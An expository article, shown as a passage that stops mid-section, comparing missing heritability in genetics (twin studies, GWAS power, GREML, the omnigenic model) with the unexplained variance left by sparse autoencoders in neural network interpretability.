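# Missing heritability and the unexplained remainder in neural network interpretability

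## Heritability, sparse autoencoders and the variance each leaves unexplained

Missing heritability is the gap between two estimates of how much genes contribute to the differences between people. One comes from twin studies, in which researchers compare how alike identical and fraternal twins are. Polderman, Benyamin and colleagues, in *Fifty Years of Twin Studies*, pooled virtually all the twin studies published between 1958 and 2012, covering 17,804 traits, and found that the share of variation attributed to genes averaged 49%. The other estimate comes from genome-wide association studies (GWAS), in which geneticists look for the responsible pieces of DNA directly. Early GWAS accounted for much less of the variation. Height, for example, has an estimated heritability of about 80%. When Manolio, Collins and colleagues (2009) reviewed the field in *Finding the missing heritability of complex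 diseases*, researchers had used data from tens of thousands of people to tie at least 40 places in the genome to height, which together explained about 5% of the variation.

Interpretability, the study of the inner workings of neural networks, has a similar gap. One of its main tools is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to reconstruct the internal state of the network being studied from a few components of a large learned dictionary. The reconstruction is never exact. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), cites a report on Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet in which SAEs of three different sizes each accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the model's internal state, leaving up to 35% unexplained. Researchers also propose small subsets of a network's parts, called circuits, as the mechanisms of particular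 behaviours. When run alone, a circuit usually reproduces only part of the behaviour.

Both fields use the term "dark matter" for what they have not explained. Manolio and colleagues report it as a term for genetic influence that researchers cannot yet detect, and *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) uses it for unexplained variance in a network's internal state. The term implies that something exists that better methods could detect, which is one of the points in dispute. "Remainder" is more neutral because it means only the part of a measured total that a decomposition does not account for. No published work seems to compare the two remainders in detail, so the parallels between them are inferences.

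### Variance and the share explained

If four people are 158, 166, 174 and 182 cm tall, their mean height is 170 cm, and they differ from it by −12, −4, 4 and 12 cm. The variance is the average of the squared differences, (144 + 16 + 16 + 144) / 4 = 80. If the two taller people carry a certain genetic variant and the two shorter people do not, the best guess of each person's height from this information alone is their group's average, 162 cm for the non-carriers and 178 cm for the carriers. Each guess is wrong by 4 cm, so the average squared error is 16. Knowing who carries the variant cuts the variance from 80 to 16, so the variant explains 64/80, or 80%, of the variance and leaves 20% unexplained.

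"Explains" has a weaker meaning here than in ordinary speech, because a variant with no effect of its own would score just as well if people happened to inherit it along with the real cause. The share explained also doesn't depend on the averages. Adding 10 cm to all four people's heights would raise the averages by 10 cm but leave the variance, the errors and the share explained unchanged.

### What heritability measures

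A variant is a place in the genome where people differ, most often by a single letter of DNA (a single nucleotide polymorphism, or SNP). Its alternative forms are called alleles, and an allele's frequency is its share of all copies of that place in the population. A variant is rare if its less common allele has a frequency below 1%. People inherit one copy of most of the genome from each parent, so a person carries zero, one or two copies of a given allele.

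Geneticists split the variance of a trait, V_P, into a part due to genes and a part due to environment, and then split the genetic part again:

V_P = V_G + V_E

V_G = V_A + V_D + V_I

V_A is the additive part, in which each copy of an allele shifts the trait by the same amount regardless of what else the person carries. V_D comes from dominance, where the effects of the two copies at one place in the genome do not simply add. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heritability* entry gives the example of an organism that grows 1.0 units high with two copies of allele a and 2.0 units with either two copies of A or one of each. If the effects were additive, it would grow 1.5 units with one of each. V_I comes from interactions between different places in the genome, called epistasis. Broad-sense heritability, V_G / V_P, includes all three parts, while narrow-sense heritability, V_A / V_P,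 includes only the additive one. Most of the argument about missing heritability concerns the narrow-sense figure, because GWAS findings are tallied by adding up separate effects. The two-line version above also omits terms for genes whose effects depend on the environment and for correlations between genes and environments, which many biologists assume are small.

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes, the methods used to estimate heritability provide no information about the mechanisms by which an individual's traits develop. Genes are essential for growing a hand with five fingers, but the heritability of finger number is low because most people with fewer than five lost them in accidents. A highly heritable trait can also change with the environment. Average height rose in many countries as nutrition improved, which is consistent with a heritability of 0.8 because heritability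 concerns the differences among people in one population at one time. Similarly, the share of variance explained in a neural network is far from an account of what the network computes.

The twin method rests on two equations. Identical twins (MZ, for monozygotic) share all their genes and, if they grow up together, a home. Fraternal twins (DZ, for dizygotic) share a home too but on average only half of the genetic differences that vary between people. Write A for the additive genetic share of the variance, C for the share due to the common environment, and r for the correlation between twins on the trait:

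r_MZ = A + C

r_DZ = A/2 + C

Subtracting the second from the first leaves A/2, so

heritability = A = 2(r_MZ − r_DZ)

Suppose identical twins correlate at 0.80 on some trait and fraternal twins at 0.45. Heritability is then 2 × (0.80 − 0.45) = 0.70. The shared environment accounts for 2 × 0.45 − 0.80 = 0.10 of the variance. The remaining 0.20 comes from whatever makes identical twins raised together differ, including measurement error. Critics dispute the formula because it relies on several assumptions, including that identical twins do not have more similar environments than fraternal twins do.

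Even without that dispute, "about half" is an uncertain estimate. Across all the traits that Polderman and colleagues collected, identical twins correlated at 0.64 and fraternal twins at 0.34. The formula gives a heritability of 0.60 and a shared environment of 0.04 for those averages, but the original studies had reported, on average, 0.49 and 0.17. The difference seems to come from how each research team chose its model. Two correlations cannot separate the shared environment from non-additive genetic effects, so teams fitted a model with whichever one better suited their own data. Polderman and colleagues show that this practice can bias the reported heritability downward by about 10%. A nationwide Danish study, *Mapping the heritability of disease* (2026), found a mean twin heritability of 0.445, against 0.593 for the earlier twin data it used as a benchmark. All of these heritability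 estimates are far larger than what the early GWAS accounted for, but the size of the gap depends on which estimate is used.

### How a GWAS tests variants

In a GWAS, researchers read each participant's DNA at several hundred thousand to more than a million SNPs and test the SNPs one at a time. For a trait like height, they count each person's copies of the less common allele (0, 1 or 2) and fit a straight line to height against that count. The slope, β, is the estimated effect in centimetres per copy. They also calculate the p-value, the probability of a slope at least that steep if the variant had no effect. For a disease, the outcome is yes or no, so the test uses logistic regression instead, as in *Privacy-preserving federated genome-wide association studies via dynamic sampling*.

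In much of science a p-value below 0.05 counts as a finding. With a million tests of variants that do nothing, about 50,000 would pass that threshold by chance, so geneticists divide 0.05 by the number of tests. *The Architecture of Risk for Type 2 Diabetes* gives the standard calculation, 0.05 / 1,000,000 = 5 × 10⁻⁸, the level of "genome-wide significance". The million is an estimate of how many independent tests the common variants amount to, since neighbouring variants tend to be inherited together and their information partly overlaps. For the same reason, a significant result identifies a region, or locus, more reliably than the one variant that matters. The MR Dictionary, a glossary for genetic epidemiology, calls the value arbitrary, like every such threshold, and recommends a stricter one when a study includes rare variants. Geneticists still had good reason to be strict, because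 before GWAS they had tested a handful of favoured genes in small samples, and other teams often could not replicate their results.

The price of the strict threshold is easy to calculate. If an allele has frequency p and shifts the trait by β per copy, the textbook formula for the variance it contributes is

2p(1 − p)β²

A genetic variant can have a real effect on a trait and still go undetected for years because it explains too little of the variance. Adult height has a standard deviation of about 7 cm, so its variance is about 49 cm². An allele with a frequency of one half that adds 0.5 cm per copy contributes 0.125 cm², or about 0.26% of the total. A study needs roughly 12,000 people for an even chance of detecting that variant at the 5 × 10⁻⁸ significance threshold. If the allele adds only 0.1 cm per copy, it contributes a twenty-fifth as much, and the study needs about 290,000 people,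 far more than any study had in 2009. An allele with a frequency of 0.1% contributes less than 0.02% of the variance even if it adds 2 cm per copy.

The shortfall was uneven across traits. In the table that Manolio and colleagues compiled, five loci explained half the heritability of age-related macular degeneration, an eye disease, while 32 loci explained 20% for Crohn's disease and 18 loci explained 6% for type 2 diabetes. For height, the table gives the share of all variation, heritable or not, and 40 loci explained 5% of it. Since 80% of the variation in height is heritable, those loci explained about a sixteenth of the heritability.

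### Activations, features and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a list of numbers, which the model's layers transform one after another. These intermediate numbers are called activations. At one layer, the activations for one token form a vector, **x**, which had fewer than 5,000 entries in each of the models that Engels and colleagues studied. The model's weights stay fixed after training, but its activations change from token to token, so they have a variance. Tokens correspond to people in genetics, and the share of variance explained again depends on the population sampled. Engels and colleagues used about 247,000 activations and left out the first 200 tokens of every passage, because early tokens are easier for SAEs to reconstruct and including them would have mixed the effect of position into the results.

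In most language models, the layers pass information through the residual stream, a running total kept as one vector per token. Each layer reads the current total, computes something from it and adds the result back in. All later layers can therefore use that result until one of them adds something that cancels it. SAEs are often trained on the residual stream because, at any depth, it holds what the earlier layers have passed on.

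Many interpretability researchers work from the hypothesis that a network represents a property of its input, such as "this text is in French", as a direction in the space of activations. They call such a property a feature. An activation is then a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present, and for any one token most features are absent. The problem therefore has an additive form much like V_A. Good evidence supports the hypothesis in particular cases, but it has known exceptions, including features that lie along a circle and need at least two dimensions.

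A space with 4,000 dimensions has room for only 4,000 directions at right angles to one another, and a language model could plausibly use many more features than that. Superposition is the proposal that networks represent more features than they have dimensions by letting the directions overlap. The overlap causes interference, because reading along one direction also picks up some of its neighbours, but this does little harm if the neighbours are rarely present at the same time. In the smallest case, two features share one dimension, with one pushing its value up and the other pushing it down. As long as they seldom occur together, the positive part of the value gives the first feature and the negative part gives the second. Shi and colleagues note that this kind of nonlinear readout recovers both features almost perfectly as they become rarer, while any purely linear readout leaves at least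 half of each feature's variance unexplained. If networks do this on a large scale, single neurons will look like mixtures of unrelated things, and researchers will have to work out the directions from the activations alone.

### The sparse autoencoder and its error

An SAE is an attempt at that. It has an encoder, which turns an activation into a list of numbers, and a decoder, which turns the list back into an activation. In the notation of Engels and colleagues:

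hidden(**x**) = σ(W_enc · (**x** − b_dec) + b_enc)

Sae(**x**) = W_dec · hidden(**x**) + b_dec

The encoder subtracts a fixed offset, b_dec, from **x** and multiplies the result by the matrix W_enc, which gives a score for each dictionary entry, or latent. The number of latents, called the dictionary width, is far larger than the number of dimensions in **x**. The function σ then sets most of the scores to zero. TopK, a common design, keeps only the k highest scores. Another design, JumpReLU, removes every score below a threshold that the SAE learns separately for each latent. Each column of W_dec is one latent's direction in activation space. The decoder multiplies the directions of the latents with nonzero scores by those scores, adds them up and adds the offset back.

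Training adjusts the matrices, the offsets and any thresholds to make this quantity small on average:

‖**x** − Sae(**x**)‖² + S(hidden(**x**))

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its copy. The second, S, is a penalty for using many latents at once. For JumpReLU it is proportional to the number of active latents, and for TopK it is zero because σ already fixes the number at k. L0 is the average number of latents active on a token. Researchers hope that each latent will match one feature, but training does not guarantee this, which is why the two have separate names. Gemma Scope is a public collection of more than 400 SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. Shi and colleagues repeat a warning from its developers that a dictionary of 30 million latents would not establish that a model has 30 million features.

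What the copy misses is the SAE error:

SaeError(**x**) = **x** − Sae(**x**)

To express it as a share, researchers divide the mean squared length of the error by the variance of the activations, which is their mean squared distance from the average activation **x̄**. The result is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU):

FVU = mean of ‖**x** − Sae(**x**)‖² / mean of ‖**x** − **x̄**‖²

The calculation is the same as for the four heights, but with vectors in place of single numbers. Suppose an activation is (6, 3, 2), the SAE reconstructs it as (6, 3, 0), and the average activation is zero. The error is (0, 0, 2), with squared length 4, and the squared length of the activation is 36 + 9 + 4 = 49. If every token's activation and error had these squared lengths, the FVU would be 4/49, about 8%.

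FVU uses squared distances, which makes errors look small. At an FVU of 0.35, the most that the Claude 3 Sonnet figure allows, the typical error is about 59% as long as the typical activation's distance from the average, since the square root of 0.35 is about 0.59. FVU also measures only how well the SAE copies the activations. "Loss recovered" measures how much of the model's performance survives when the copy replaces the original activations, and it can give a very different remainder.

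Part of an SAE's unexplained variance is deliberate, because researchers accept some error in exchange for a description short enough to read. Without the sparsity penalty, a wide enough autoencoder could copy every activation perfectly, but nobody would learn anything from it. The GWAS threshold also deliberately leaves out real contributions, in this case to limit false findings. In both fields, the data could account for some of the missing variance, but researchers' rules about what to count exclude it.

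### Four possible sources of a remainder

Manolio and colleagues listed the explanations that geneticists had proposed by 2009: many more variants with smaller effects, rarer variants that genotyping chips detected poorly, structural changes such as deleted or duplicated stretches of DNA, interactions between genes that studies had little power to detect, and a failure to allow properly for the environment that relatives share. The chips read both rare variants and structural changes poorly, so the list reduces to four sources: small effects, poorly measured variants, interactions and a wrong estimate of total heritability. All four have plausible counterparts in neural networks, though some match more loosely than others.

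The missing contributions may be of the same kind as those already found, but individually too weak to pass the detection threshold. If so, more data should keep revealing them, and a method such as GREML, which estimates the joint contribution of all measured variants without identifying any of them, should recover much of the missing share at once. In a network, the missing contributions may come from weak or rare features that an SAE leaves out because its dictionary has too few latents. Shi and colleagues describe experiments on artificial data with known features in which SAEs recovered mostly the frequent ones. A wider dictionary should capture more of the weak and rare features.

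**Unmeasured things.** Early genotyping chips concentrated on variants carried by at least 5% of the population. Adding participants could not reveal a variant if the chip recorded neither it nor a correlated neighbour. An SAE receives the whole activation at its layer but misses what it cannot express. Engels and colleagues consider the possibility that activations contain a dense component, spread over too many directions for a few latents to capture. An SAE trained at one layer also has no access to how a feature develops over several layers. The analogy is weakest for rarity, because rare variants were mostly a measurement problem, whereas rare features are already in the recorded activations and seem more like variants with small effects.

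When genetic variants interact, so that one matters only in the presence of another, adding their separate effects gives the wrong answer even if the study has measured both. An SAE also reconstructs a model's activations as a sum, so it handles structure poorly when that structure doesn't break into separate directions. For example, it can only approximate a curved feature with many short straight pieces. Circuits are a closer parallel, because removing two components together can do more or less damage than the two separate removals would suggest.

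The unexplained remainder is the total minus the explained part, so an error in the total carries over to the remainder. Manolio and colleagues point out that if a heritability estimate is too high, no set of variants could account for all of it. They thought an overestimate was unlikely for height because of a study of full siblings. Siblings share half their DNA on average, but in that study the proportion ranged from 37% to 62%. Testing whether pairs who shared more DNA were also closer in height again gave a heritability of 0.8, without relying on the twin assumptions. The total for an SAE can be computed directly by anyone with access to the model, who can record its activations and calculate their variance. But activation variance might not be the right thing to explain. Some of it may not affect anything the model goes on to do, and an SAE that left that part out would have a higher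 FVU without missing anything important.

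## Genetic effects too small to detect one at a time

The gap got its name in November 2008, when Brendan Maher published a news feature in *Nature* called *The case of the missing heritability*. Three research groups had just linked more than 40 genes to height, the largest group by searching the genomes of over 30,000 people. In Maher's example, the tallest 5% of a population stand 29 cm above the shortest 5%. Genes account for about 27 cm of that difference, and the variants known in 2008 accounted for about 6 cm. This matches the usual figure of 5%, which is a share of variance. Variance uses squared distances, so the equivalent share in centimetres is the square root of 0.05, or 22%, and 22% of 27 cm is about 6 cm.

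In February 2009 the US National Human Genome Research Institute held a workshop on the unexplained share of heritability, and Manolio and colleagues published the resulting review that October. They found no consensus on which of the proposed explanations to pursue first. Much of the speculation at the time concerned rarer variants with fairly large effects, because relatively few of them could explain a lot. For example, twenty variants with a frequency of 1%, each tripling the odds of disease, would account for most of the tendency of type 2 diabetes to run in families. But Manolio and colleagues observed that for several conditions the number of known variants had grown with the size of the studies, as it would if many variants had effects still too weak to detect.

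### The power of a single test

Suppose that 10,000 independent variants affect a trait equally and together explain half of its variance. Each variant then explains

q² = 0.5 / 10,000 = 0.00005

or 0.005% of the variance. To test a variant, geneticists divide its estimated effect by the standard error of the estimate, which gives a z-score. For a variant with no effect, z varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1. For a variant that explains a share q² of the variance, it varies around a mean of about

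√(N × q²)

where N is the number of participants. The usual significance threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁸ corresponds to a z-score of 5.45 in either direction. The chance of detecting the variant, known as the power of the study, is therefore the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds 5.45 − √(N × q²).

| Participants | Mean z-score | Shortfall from 5.45 | Chance of detection | Expected number found |
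|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.71 | 4.74 | about 1 in a million | 0.01 |
| 300,000 | 3.87 | 1.58 | 5.7% | about 570 |
| 1,000,000 | 7.07 | −1.62 | 95% | about 9,500 |

A study of 10,000 people would almost certainly find nothing. A study of 300,000 would find about 6% of the variants, which together explain 3% of the variance, and geneticists would report a gap of 47 percentage points. With a million people, the gap would nearly close, even though the trait and its genetics are the same as in the smaller studies.

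Variants that only just pass the threshold also look stronger than they are, because most of them passed partly by chance. Geneticists call this the winner's curse. In the 300,000-person study, the variants that pass have an average z-score of about 5.9 instead of 3.87, so their estimated effects are roughly 50% too large.

Real effects differ in size, so discoveries start earlier and come more gradually than in this example. *Quantitative Genetics in the Genomics Era* describes a height study of more than 180,000 people that raised the count to 180 loci. Together they explained just over 10% of the variance, and no single SNP explained more than 0.11%. The researchers estimated that finding every remaining common variant with effects of similar size would raise this to only about 16%. If common variants explained much more than that, most of them had to have even smaller effects.

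In studies of disease too, an allele with a strong effect can be hard to detect because it is rare. *Common Disease Is More Complex Than Implied by the Core Gene Omnigenic Model* (Wray, Wijmenga and colleagues, 2018) gives an example for a disease that affects 1% of people. A study has equal power to detect an allele with a frequency of 0.1% that nearly triples the odds of disease and an allele with a frequency of 50% that raises the odds by 10%.

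### Estimating a total without finding its parts

Data that cannot identify a single variant can still contain strong evidence about all of them together. In the 10,000-person study, each z-score has a mean of only 0.71, which is too small to identify individual variants. But the average of z² is 1 for variants that have no effect and 1 + 0.71², or about 1.5, for the variants in this study. Over 10,000 variants, chance moves that average by only a few hundredths, so an excess of 0.5 is far too large to be due to chance. Multiplying the excess by the number of variants and dividing by the number of people gives 0.5, the correct share of the variance. The calculation gives the correct total here without identifying which variants are responsible.

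GREML, short for genomic-relatedness-based restricted maximum likelihood, relies on the same principle but starts from people instead of variants. Manolio and colleagues had already pointed out that dense genetic data made it feasible to estimate heritability from people who were not close relatives. The model is

**y** = **Wu** + **e**

Here **y** is the list of everyone's heights, after adjustment for the average, age and sex. **W** is a table with a row for each person and a column for each SNP, **u** is the list of SNP effects, and **e** is everything else that influences height. The entries of **W** are allele counts on a standard scale:

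w = (x − 2p) / √(2p(1 − p))

where x is the number of copies a person carries (0, 1 or 2) and p is the allele's frequency. Every column then has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

With hundreds of thousands of SNPs and only a few thousand people, ordinary regression cannot determine **u**, because infinitely many sets of effects would fit the heights perfectly. GREML avoids this problem by treating the effects as random draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance σ_u². It estimates that single variance rather than each effect. Together, m SNPs contribute σ_g² = mσ_u² to the variance in height.

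The next step is to calculate how similar each pair of people is across all the SNPs:

**A** = **WW**′ / m

The entry for two people is the average, over SNPs, of the product of their standardized counts. For an allele with a frequency of 0.5, the product is +2 if both people have two copies and −2 if one has two copies and the other has none. For an allele with a frequency of 0.1, the product is +18 if both have two copies, because a match on an uncommon allele is much less likely to be a coincidence. The average entry over all pairs of different people is about zero, so a positive entry means that the two people are more genetically similar than two typical strangers.

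The variance of **Wu** is **WW**′σ_u², which equals **A**σ_g². If the other influences on height are independent from person to person, then

var(**y**) = **A**σ_g² + **I**σ_e²

where **I** is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. According to this equation, the heights of two different people should resemble each other in proportion to their entry in **A**. Restricted maximum likelihood is a standard procedure for finding the values of σ_g² and σ_e² under which the observed heights are most probable. SNP heritability is the ratio

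h²_SNP = σ_g² / (σ_g² + σ_e²)

The algebra is not specific to DNA, so researchers could in principle apply the method to the weak components of a neural network.

### The 2010 estimate for height

Yang, Benyamin and colleagues (2010), in *Common SNPs explain a large proportion of heritability for human height*, applied this method to 3,925 Australians and 294,831 SNPs. They kept only people no more closely related than distant cousins, because close relatives also share homes and habits. Together, the SNPs explained 45% of the variance in height, with a standard error of 8 percentage points. The roughly 50 variants that had by then passed the significance threshold explained about 5%. On these figures, nearly nine tenths of the variance explained by the SNPs came from those with effects too small to detect individually.

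Each pair of people carried very little signal. As a check, Yang and colleagues plotted each pair's squared difference in height, in standardized units, against the pair's genetic similarity, A. The fitted line was 1.98 − 1.01 × A, so the expected squared difference was 1.96 for a pair with a similarity of 0.02, close to the maximum they allowed, and 2.00 for a pair at −0.02. But 3,925 people form 7.7 million pairs, and the slope came from many of them rather than a few outliers. This cruder method gave an estimate of 51%, reasonably close to the main one.

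Yang and colleagues then asked why the figure was 45% rather than 80%. The SNPs on a chip are mostly markers, which reflect a causal variant only to the extent that people inherit the two together, a correlation known as linkage disequilibrium. Because the causal variants were unknown, Yang and colleagues used some of the chip's SNPs as stand-ins and measured how well genetic similarity at the other SNPs predicted similarity at the stand-ins. Correcting for the imperfect match raised the estimate to 54%. Restricting the stand-ins to SNPs whose less common allele had a frequency below 10% raised the estimate to 84%.

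The 84% figure had a standard error of 16 points and depended on an assumption about the frequencies of variants that nobody had identified. Yang and colleagues presented it as evidence that such variants *could* account for all of height's heritability. Their simulations support the correction. For a simulated trait with a heritability of 0.8 and 2,000 causal variants of this less common kind, the chip's other SNPs gave an estimate of only 0.43, and the correction raised it to 0.80. The 45% figure is much better established than any higher estimate, and it was enough to show that small effects accounted for a large part of the gap.

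They also ruled out interactions between genes as an explanation, because narrow-sense heritability excludes them by definition. However, estimates of it may not exclude them. Manolio and colleagues note that dominance and gene–gene interactions can inflate estimates from family studies and so widen the apparent gap.

### Disputes over the method

GREML attributes any link between genetic similarity and height to the SNPs and the variants inherited with them. If people in one region ate better and also shared more alleles, the method would count some of diet's effect as genetic. Yang and colleagues tried to exclude this by adjusting for up to ten measures of European ancestry, which barely changed the result. They also estimated the genetic similarity of each pair of people separately from different chromosomes. Pairs with a recent common ancestor should be similar on all their chromosomes,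 but they found no correlation between the estimates.

These checks didn't satisfy everyone. *Methodological Considerations in Estimation of Phenotype Heritability Using Genome-Wide SNP Data* estimated the SNP heritability of height at 44.7% in 14,419 African-American adults, almost the same as in the Australian sample, but still raised the concern that low levels of hidden relatedness could bias the estimate. GREML will also count some effects of upbringing as SNP heritability if a mother's genes affect how she raises her child and the child inherits those genes.

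The standard model also assumes that SNPs of every frequency contribute the same variance on average. This requires an allele with a frequency of 1% to have about five times the effect per copy of an allele with a frequency of 50%. If causal variants follow a different pattern, or tend to lie in parts of the genome with unusually strong or weak linkage disequilibrium, the estimate can be too high or too low. Later versions of GREML group SNPs by frequency and linkage disequilibrium and estimate a separate variance for each group.

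In 2016 Krishna Kumar and colleagues made a more basic objection, that GREML could not give reliable or stable estimates from the SNP data then available. A reply published that year, *GCTA-GREML accounts for linkage disequilibrium when estimating genetic variance from genome-wide SNPs*, attributed the criticism to a misunderstanding of models with random effects. The critics responded that the main claims against them were statistically invalid. Results from 2010 support the stability of GREML estimates, at least for height. When Yang and colleagues reran the analysis on random subsets of people, the average estimate did not depend on the sample size, although individual estimates became noisier. The corrected estimate also stayed at about 54% when they used as few as 10% of the SNPs.

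Stable estimates could still share a bias, so the best check is prediction. Manolio and colleagues had proposed using known variants to predict the trait in new people. If the variants explain all the additive genetic variance, the squared correlation between predicted and actual values will equal the heritability. A GREML estimate alone does not make such a prediction possible. *High heritability does not imply accurate prediction under the small additive effects hypothesis* (Frouin, Dandine-Roulland and colleagues, 2020) shows that the GREML model is closely linked to ridge regression, which shrinks every estimated effect towards zero. When SNPs far outnumber people, the data contain so little information about each SNP that predictions can be poor even for a highly heritable trait, and passing the test would take much larger samples.

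### From 25% to 40% of the variance in height

Geneticists reviewed the problem again at a US National Institutes of Health meeting in May 2018. Kasapi and Stephan (2018), in *Missing Heritability, Ten Years on*, summarize a talk in which Peter Visscher, who had worked on both the 2009 review and the first GREML study, set out the estimates for height:

| Source of the estimate | Share of variance in height |
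|---|---|
| Twin and family studies | 80% |
| Comparisons within families | 70% |
| Chip SNPs plus variants inferred from sequenced genomes | 60% |
| All SNPs on the chip | 45% |
| Individually significant SNPs | 25% |

The 20 points between the two lowest figures come from small effects among the SNPs on the chip, and larger samples should detect them. The next 15 points come from variants missing from the chip that geneticists could infer from neighbouring SNPs. The rest of the gap could reflect rare variants, which require whole-genome sequencing to detect, or an overestimate in the family studies.

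Height is an unusually favourable case. In a follow-up with 11,586 people, Yang (2011) again estimated its SNP heritability at about 45%, but obtained only about 17% for body mass index. *Omnigenic architecture of human complex traits* (Pritchard, 2018) reports that the 108 significant loci then known for schizophrenia accounted for about 10% of the explained variance. At the same meeting, Naomi Wray reported that the gap between SNP heritability and family-based estimates was larger for common diseases than for traits such as height. This may be partly because a single diagnosis can cover several biologically different conditions.

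In 2022 the GIANT consortium, an international group that pools genetic studies of height and body size, combined its data with those of the testing company 23andMe. The analysis covered 5.4 million people from 281 studies and found 12,111 SNPs with independent, significant links to height (each SNP adds information beyond what its neighbours provide). In people of European ancestry who had not taken part, a score based on these SNPs predicted about 40% of the variance in height. A score using all roughly 1.1 million common SNPs in the reference panel predicted 45%, the same figure that GREML had given twelve years earlier with data from fewer than 4,000 people.

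This is much stronger evidence than another GREML estimate, because a score that only fitted noise would not predict height in new people. Differences in ancestry or upbringing could still improve its predictions, but the score also explained about a third of the variance in height between siblings, who have the same ancestry and usually grow up together. Most of the 45% therefore seems to reflect genetic differences rather than shared background.

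The 12,111 SNPs fall into 7,209 segments that cover about 21% of the genome. In people of European ancestry, these segments contain essentially all of the heritability due to common SNPs. Control segments drawn around random SNPs with similar properties contained only about 27% of that heritability. The segments cover as much as 21% of the genome partly because the researchers included 35,000 letters of DNA on either side of each SNP. The true causal variants must occupy far less of the genome, but the study could not locate them more precisely.

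About three quarters of the participants had predominantly European ancestry, and the scores worked much less well for other ancestries. The 12,111 SNPs explained only 10–20% of the variance in height in these groups, and as little as 9% among people of African ancestry in the UK Biobank, a large British health study. The underlying biology still seems to be similar across ancestry groups, since the estimated effects of significant SNPs correlated at between 0.64 and 0.99. Differences in allele frequencies and linkage disequilibrium could explain up to 84% of the loss of accuracy between European and African ancestries. A marker that people in one population usually inherit along with a causal variant may be a poor predictor of that variant in another.

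Returns from larger samples had also begun to diminish. Increasing the European-ancestry sample from 2.5 million to 4 million raised the number of significant SNPs from 7,020 to 9,863 but improved prediction by less than 2.7 percentage points. Geneticists needed about 10,000 SNPs to account for 80–90% of SNP heritability, whereas an earlier projection had suggested that just over 3 million people would be enough to find 6,000–7,000 SNPs accounting for more than 90%. If the projections for other traits are off by a similar factor, a comparable result would take about 35 million people for schizophrenia and 50 million for body mass index.

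### The omnigenic model

Once geneticists had accepted that thousands of weak variants affect a trait, they had to explain why so much of the genome was involved. In *An expanded view of complex traits*, Boyle, Li and Pritchard (2017) examined a height study in which 697 significant loci explained 16% of the variance. They estimated from the results for all SNPs, significant or not, that 62% of common SNPs are associated with some effect on height, mostly because they are correlated with nearby causal variants. They also estimated that more than 100,000 SNPs affect height themselves. The median SNP was associated with a height difference of 0.14 mm, a tenth of the median for significant SNPs. Even SNPs with p-values as high as 0.5 tended to have effects in the same direction in a separate sample, which would not happen if their apparent effects were only noise.

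Boyle and colleagues concluded in 2017 that most 100,000-letter stretches of the genome contain something that affects height. Later work found that 21% of the genome holds nearly all of the common-SNP heritability, which is hard to reconcile with that conclusion. Both results can be right if the effects elsewhere are real but so small that they add up to almost nothing. Otherwise the 2017 estimate, which relied on simplifying assumptions, was too high. Either way, thousands of segments affect height, far more than we would expect if it depended on a few growth pathways.

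The omnigenic model, proposed to explain these small effects, divides genes into two groups. Core genes affect a disease directly, through roles that biologists can interpret. Peripheral genes are the other genes active in the relevant tissue. Genes regulate one another through densely connected networks, so most peripheral genes are only a few steps from a core gene, and a variant that alters a peripheral gene's activity will slightly alter the core gene's activity too. Peripheral genes may outnumber core genes by 100 to 1 or more. Suppose that 100 core genes each explain 0.05% of the variance and 10,000 peripheral genes each explain 0.004%. The core genes would explain 5% in total and the peripheral genes 40%, even though each core gene explains over ten times as much as each peripheral gene.

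Some of the evidence fits this picture well. In schizophrenia, SNPs near genes active mainly in the brain contributed the most heritability per SNP, but genes active in many tissues contributed more overall because there are more of them. For schizophrenia, Crohn's disease and rheumatoid arthritis, how much heritability each functional category of genes contributed depended largely on the category's size. The rare variants with large effects on schizophrenia were much more clearly concentrated in genes for synapses and other neuronal functions, as expected if rare, damaging mutations reveal the core genes.

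Wray and colleagues agreed that very many variants contribute to common diseases but doubted that a small set of core genes exists. They argued that "omnigenic" describes the same genetic architecture as the infinitesimal model, a century-old approximation in which every locus has a tiny effect. They considered core genes the new part of the proposal and thought the evidence for them was weak. Sequencing the protein-coding DNA of 4,877 people with schizophrenia had not linked any individual gene to the disease through an excess of rare variants. Biologists also know too little about most genes to rule out a direct role for those genes. If a disease has a great many core genes, the omnigenic model becomes hard to distinguish from a model without core genes.

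This disagreement affects what geneticists should do next. Boyle and colleagues recommended sequencing protein-coding DNA to find rare variants with large effects, which might identify more core genes. Wray and colleagues warned against designing experiments around the search for core genes and considered sample size the main constraint. They also pointed out that a weak statistical effect is a poor guide to medical importance. Many approved drugs act on genes whose common variants have only small effects on disease risk. These drugs can still work because a drug can change a gene's activity much more than a common variant does.

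Boyle and colleagues acknowledged that the distinction between core and peripheral genes might be a matter of degree and that some diseases may have no core genes. Under one formal definition they offered, the genotypes and activity of peripheral genes provide no further information about the disease once those of all the core genes are known. Testing this would require a detailed map of how genes influence one another in each type of cell, which biologists did not have. *Trans Effects on Gene Expression Can Drive Omnigenic Inheritance* (Liu, Li and Pritchard, 2019) turned the idea into a formal model in which most heritability comes from the weak effects of distant parts of the genome on core genes.

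Geneticists can therefore account for nearly all of the common-SNP heritability of height without knowing how most of the variants act. The 2022 analysis found that studies of about 250,000 people were enough to identify the same broad groups of genes as the study of 5.4 million. The larger samples greatly improved prediction and showed more precisely where the variants lie, but the researchers still described identifying the responsible genes and their mechanisms as a key bottleneck.

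## Rare variants and whole-genome sequencing

All common variants together would explain only about 45% of the variance in height, compared with the twin estimate of about 80%. Geneticists distinguish two parts of the missing heritability. "Hiding" heritability is the difference between what the individually significant variants explain and what all the measured variants explain together. It shrinks as samples grow, and for height it has nearly disappeared. "Still-missing" heritability is the difference between the SNP heritability of common variants and the heritability estimated from relatives. Adding participants won't close this gap, because either the responsible variants are not in the data or the estimate from relatives is too high.

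### Why genotyping arrays miss rare variants

A genotyping array is a chip that reads a fixed list of positions in the genome. The arrays used for the UK Biobank recorded 812,428 variants, according to *From Normal Variation in Sleep to Clinical Sleep Disorders*. They pick up any other variant only through its linkage disequilibrium with a marker on the chip, which geneticists measure as r². If a causal variant contributes V_C to the variance of a trait, the variance visible at the marker is

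V_M = r² × V_C

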